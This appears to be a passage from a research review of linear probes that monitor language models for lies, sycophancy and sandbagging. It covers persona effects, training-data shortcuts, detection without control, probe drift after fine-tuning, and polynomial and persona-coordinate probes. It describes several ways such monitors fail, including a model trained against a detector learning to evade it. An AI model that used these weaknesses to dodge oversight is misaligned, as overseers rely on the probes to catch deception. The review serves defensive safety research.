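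A monitor's probe may classify a falsehood that suits the character as true, and the model's answer could change without a matching change in the probe's reading. Ghosh is fairly confident about the persona's effect but less so about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Other directions could still carry information about truth to the answer, since Ying and colleagues found at least five, one after another, that tracked truth across domains.

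*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found much less movement in the probes' readings. It compared false statements that Charles Darwin would have accepted, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light, with false statements he would have rejected, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Because both kinds are false today, any difference between their readings should come mainly from the persona. When a prompt or simple fine-tuning induced a persona, the model said what the character would say, but the probe's readings hardly moved toward "true".

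The two studies disagree less than it seems. Ghosh's percentages describe what the models said, and Sturgeon and colleagues' models also voiced the characters' false beliefs. Both studies found that probe readings shift selectively toward the character's worldview. In Sturgeon and colleagues' data, falsehoods the character would accept consistently scored as less false than those the character would reject. The studies differ on the size of the shift, possibly because they used different models, statements or layers. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain sentences without chat formatting. In Llama, it worked on chats at the deeper layers but was no better than chance at the shallow ones.

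The problem also affects traits such as assertiveness. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* computed directions for such traits under several personas and found that the same trait was represented differently depending on which persona was active. Probe performance varied along with the representation. A probe trained on the default Assistant may therefore become less accurate as a model drifts away from that persona, which is also when harmful replies become more likely.

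### Shortcuts in the training data

A probe's perfect score on subjects it wasn't trained on doesn't show that it detects deception. For *Rift*, Nyoma collected honest answers and lies about 12 facts in each of three subjects: geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject scored an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the others. But Nyoma prompted every lie with the same template, which began by inviting the model to play a fiction game, and prompted the honest answers with short, direct questions. A probe that detected only the template would also have scored 1.000.

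Nyoma acknowledged this and added a second way of eliciting lies, a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within the same model and 0.821 when the model also changed. So the probes detect something besides one template's wording, though less reliably than the perfect scores suggest.

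The probe may still be using another shortcut by detecting the request to say something false, which appears in both formats but not in the honest prompts. Prompt length may also affect how well a probe transfers between models. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the lying ones, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the padding itself, so the cause of that failure is uncertain.

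Probes can also use individual words as shortcuts. *The Illusion of Intent* studied probes that detect malicious intent in agents. When it removed the words that best predicted the label, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper interprets this as reliance on surface cues, and the probes clearly did depend on those words. But a probe with no remaining information would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that when a benign prompt is paired with a malicious one, the probe rates the benign prompt as more malicious over 90% of the time, so the activations still distinguish the two groups. Either the probe learned some weights that point the wrong way, or removing the words created a new difference between the groups.

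*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found a smaller drop for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. It filtered out text that revealed the behavior, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning, and the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. Some decline is expected, because the filter removes genuine evidence as well as shortcuts. But a probe is most useful when the text doesn't reveal the behavior, because a language model reading the transcript can detect the behavior in the other cases.

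### Detecting a behavior without controlling it

Another possible weakness is that the model may not use the direction the probe reads. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* compared three uses of a direction: detecting a behavior, steering it, and silencing it by ablation. It tested directions for refusal and sycophancy in four model families, computed either as a difference in means or by logistic regression. Steering along any of these directions changed the behavior, but ablating them sometimes did not reduce it:

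| Model and behavior | Does ablating the difference in means reduce it? | Does ablating the logistic regression direction reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2, refusal | No, refusals rose by 3 points | Yes |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Yes | No |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | No | Not in 3 of 4 versions |

The post says that every direction detected its behavior with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but it also lists 0.49 for the difference-in-means direction in Mistral. So in most cases, a direction passed the two usual tests, detection and steering, even when the model didn't seem to depend on it.

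Its proposed explanation is that a difference in means combines the direction the model uses with other properties that differ between the two groups, such as formality. For example, suppose the first coordinate controls refusal and the second measures formality. If refused requests average 5 higher than the other group on the first and 10 higher on the second, the difference in means lies along (1, 2). Ablating that direction from an informal request at (5, 0) leaves (4, −2), so the refusal coordinate only falls from 5 to 4.

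However, this explanation is incomplete. Ablating a difference in means removes the whole average gap between the two groups of examples at the layer where a researcher computes the difference, whatever the gap consists of. A request at (5, 10) would move to (0, 0). Confounding can therefore explain why individual refusals survive when formality and refusal don't occur together, but it doesn't easily explain why refusals in general would survive. Later layers may also restore the signal, as the post acknowledges.

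To reduce the confounding, the post removes the direction along which examples within each group vary most, then recomputes the difference in means. In Gemma, ablating the new direction cut refusals by 17 percentage points. The post recommends checking how much this correction changes the direction, then testing the better candidate by ablation. In 22 tests, this procedure found all 17 directions that could suppress the behavior and gave a warning in the other five tests. Its cutoff came from the same data, so it may make errors on other data.

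A monitor can detect a behavior using a direction that doesn't control it. For example, a probe can detect lies from a property that accompanies lying but doesn't cause it. However, that property may be absent in a new setting, or training may remove it without making the model more honest. These failures are less likely if the model uses the direction to produce the behavior.

The deception direction in *Rift* could also detect lies but not control them, at least in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding it when the model was answering honestly produced incoherent replies, such as "Snowfall" instead of "Everest". All eight replies initially looked like lies because they lacked the correct word, but none contained a plausible false answer. Subtracting the direction when the model was lying never made it tell the truth. This failure may depend on the model or the direction, since Luikham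 made Llama 3.1 70B fabricate answers by steering.

### When the model changes

When developers continue training a model, a probe keeps producing scores even if those scores no longer mean the same thing. Sturgeon and colleagues found that simple fine-tuning on a historical character left the truth direction almost unchanged. Training on harmful advice, which produces emergent misalignment, rotated the direction and raised the probe's truth scores for a broad range of falsehoods, including ones unrelated to the training data.

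The models' replies also changed. When a user challenged their false claims, the model trained to speak as Darwin largely withdrew them, while a misaligned model defended its false claims about half the time. It defended them more readily than ordinary true claims, so stubbornness alone doesn't explain the result. If training has changed what a model believes, a detector based on its old beliefs could flag a false statement as a lie even though the model now believes it.

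The earlier interference example shows why a rotated direction could go unnoticed. Suppose training turns the target direction by 60° while the noise stays the same. The cosine of 60° is 0.5, so the target adds only 0.5 to the score. At the threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the probe would catch about 23% of positive cases instead of 81%. It would still flag 1% of harmless cases, so its alarm rate on ordinary traffic, which is nearly all harmless, would look normal.

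*A necessity check for linear safety probes* mentions a companion experiment in which fine-tuning also separated detection from control, but gives no figures. It quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during training. An operator would therefore need to retest a probe on labeled examples after each update.

Work by Cundy and Gleave, cited in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, suggests that training a model against a detector can also weaken the detector, because the model may learn to evade it instead of becoming honest.

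### Probes on persona coordinates

One way to avoid shortcuts is to give the probe fewer features to learn from. To detect deception, *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* had the model play eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator), seven honest ones (such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker), and a default assistant. It averaged the activations for each character, ran a principal component analysis on the averages, and gave the probe only a new reply's coordinates along the top three components.

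The tests of the method covered five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, mainly in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Probes that read only the three persona coordinates transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes that read the full activation. The gains were largest where the full-activation probes had transferred poorly. Some scores fell when the training and test data came from the same dataset, possibly because the three coordinates leave out details that are useful only within that dataset.

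The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. Persona coordinates improved transfer between the groups. Coordinates built from both deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped many probes transfer between the two behaviors. These probes would suit a general alarm but would be less useful for telling deception from sycophancy.

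A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave broadly similar results, but nobody has shown that the method works in much larger models. The test sets were small, with 22 to 201 examples each. The method could also increase false alarms on fiction, because a model's activations may shift along the same persona directions when it writes a villain for a user's novel as when it deceives the user. The ten datasets test deception and sycophancy but don't include harmless fiction.

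### Polynomial probes

Other researchers give the probe more flexibility instead. A linear probe can't detect a combination of features if neither feature is informative by itself. Suppose one coordinate, a, is +1 when the model answers yes and −1 when it answers no, and another, b, records in the same way what the model believes. A lie is a mismatch:

| Answer (a) | Belief (b) | Reply | (a − b)² |
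|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Honest | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | Honest | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | Lie | 4 |
| −1 | +1 | Lie | 4 |

If the four cases are equally common, every linear probe on these two coordinates has an AUROC of 0.5, while the squared difference separates lies from honest replies perfectly. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build probes that can include such terms. The version with squared terms is

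score = c + w · h + Σ_r λ_r (u_r · h)²

where c is a constant, each u_r is a learned direction and λ_r is its weight. Higher-order versions add cubes and so on. They train the linear part first, freeze it, and then add one order at a time. A monitor can therefore stop after the linear part if the result is clear and compute the other terms only for doubtful cases.

On a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, these polynomial probes were up to 10% more accurate than linear ones, but only for some categories of harm in some of the four models. They matched or outperformed small neural networks of the same size, and their terms show which combinations of coordinates contributed to a score. The cascade did about as well as the full polynomial with only slightly more parameters than a linear probe.

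Oldfield and colleagues did not test their polynomial probes on deception or personas, so it is unclear whether the probes would help with overlapping modes. A linear probe could be enough if an earlier layer has already computed the mismatch between answer and belief. More flexible probes can also learn more complicated shortcuts. Any gain may be modest, since Hollinsworth and colleagues found that simple and complex lie detectors trained on broad data performed similarly on most of the larger models. The polynomial probes also average a prompt's activations before scoring it, which could dilute the signal from a harmful passage in a long text.

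### Retraining on data from use

The most direct remedy is to retrain the probe on examples from the setting where it will run. The training data will then contain the features that interfere with the probe in use, so the probe can learn to cancel them. Such training helped both McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes and Kramár and colleagues' attention probe for long texts.

Retraining a probe on examples from use doesn't automatically remove a shortcut. If nearly every false statement in the new data comes from role-play, the probe may again learn to detect role-play rather than falsehood. The questions added in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* were artificial and about chemical symbols, but they helped because they separated truth from obedience. An operator may therefore need to write examples of combinations that rarely occur in use, such as a true statement that breaks an instruction.

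Labels are harder to get for lies than for harmful requests, because a reviewer has to know what the model believes as well as what it said. Lies may also be rare. If one conversation in ten thousand contains a lie, a reviewer would have to read about 160,000 random conversations to find 16. Reviewing only the conversations that the probe flags would take much less reading, but it would find only lies the probe already catches.
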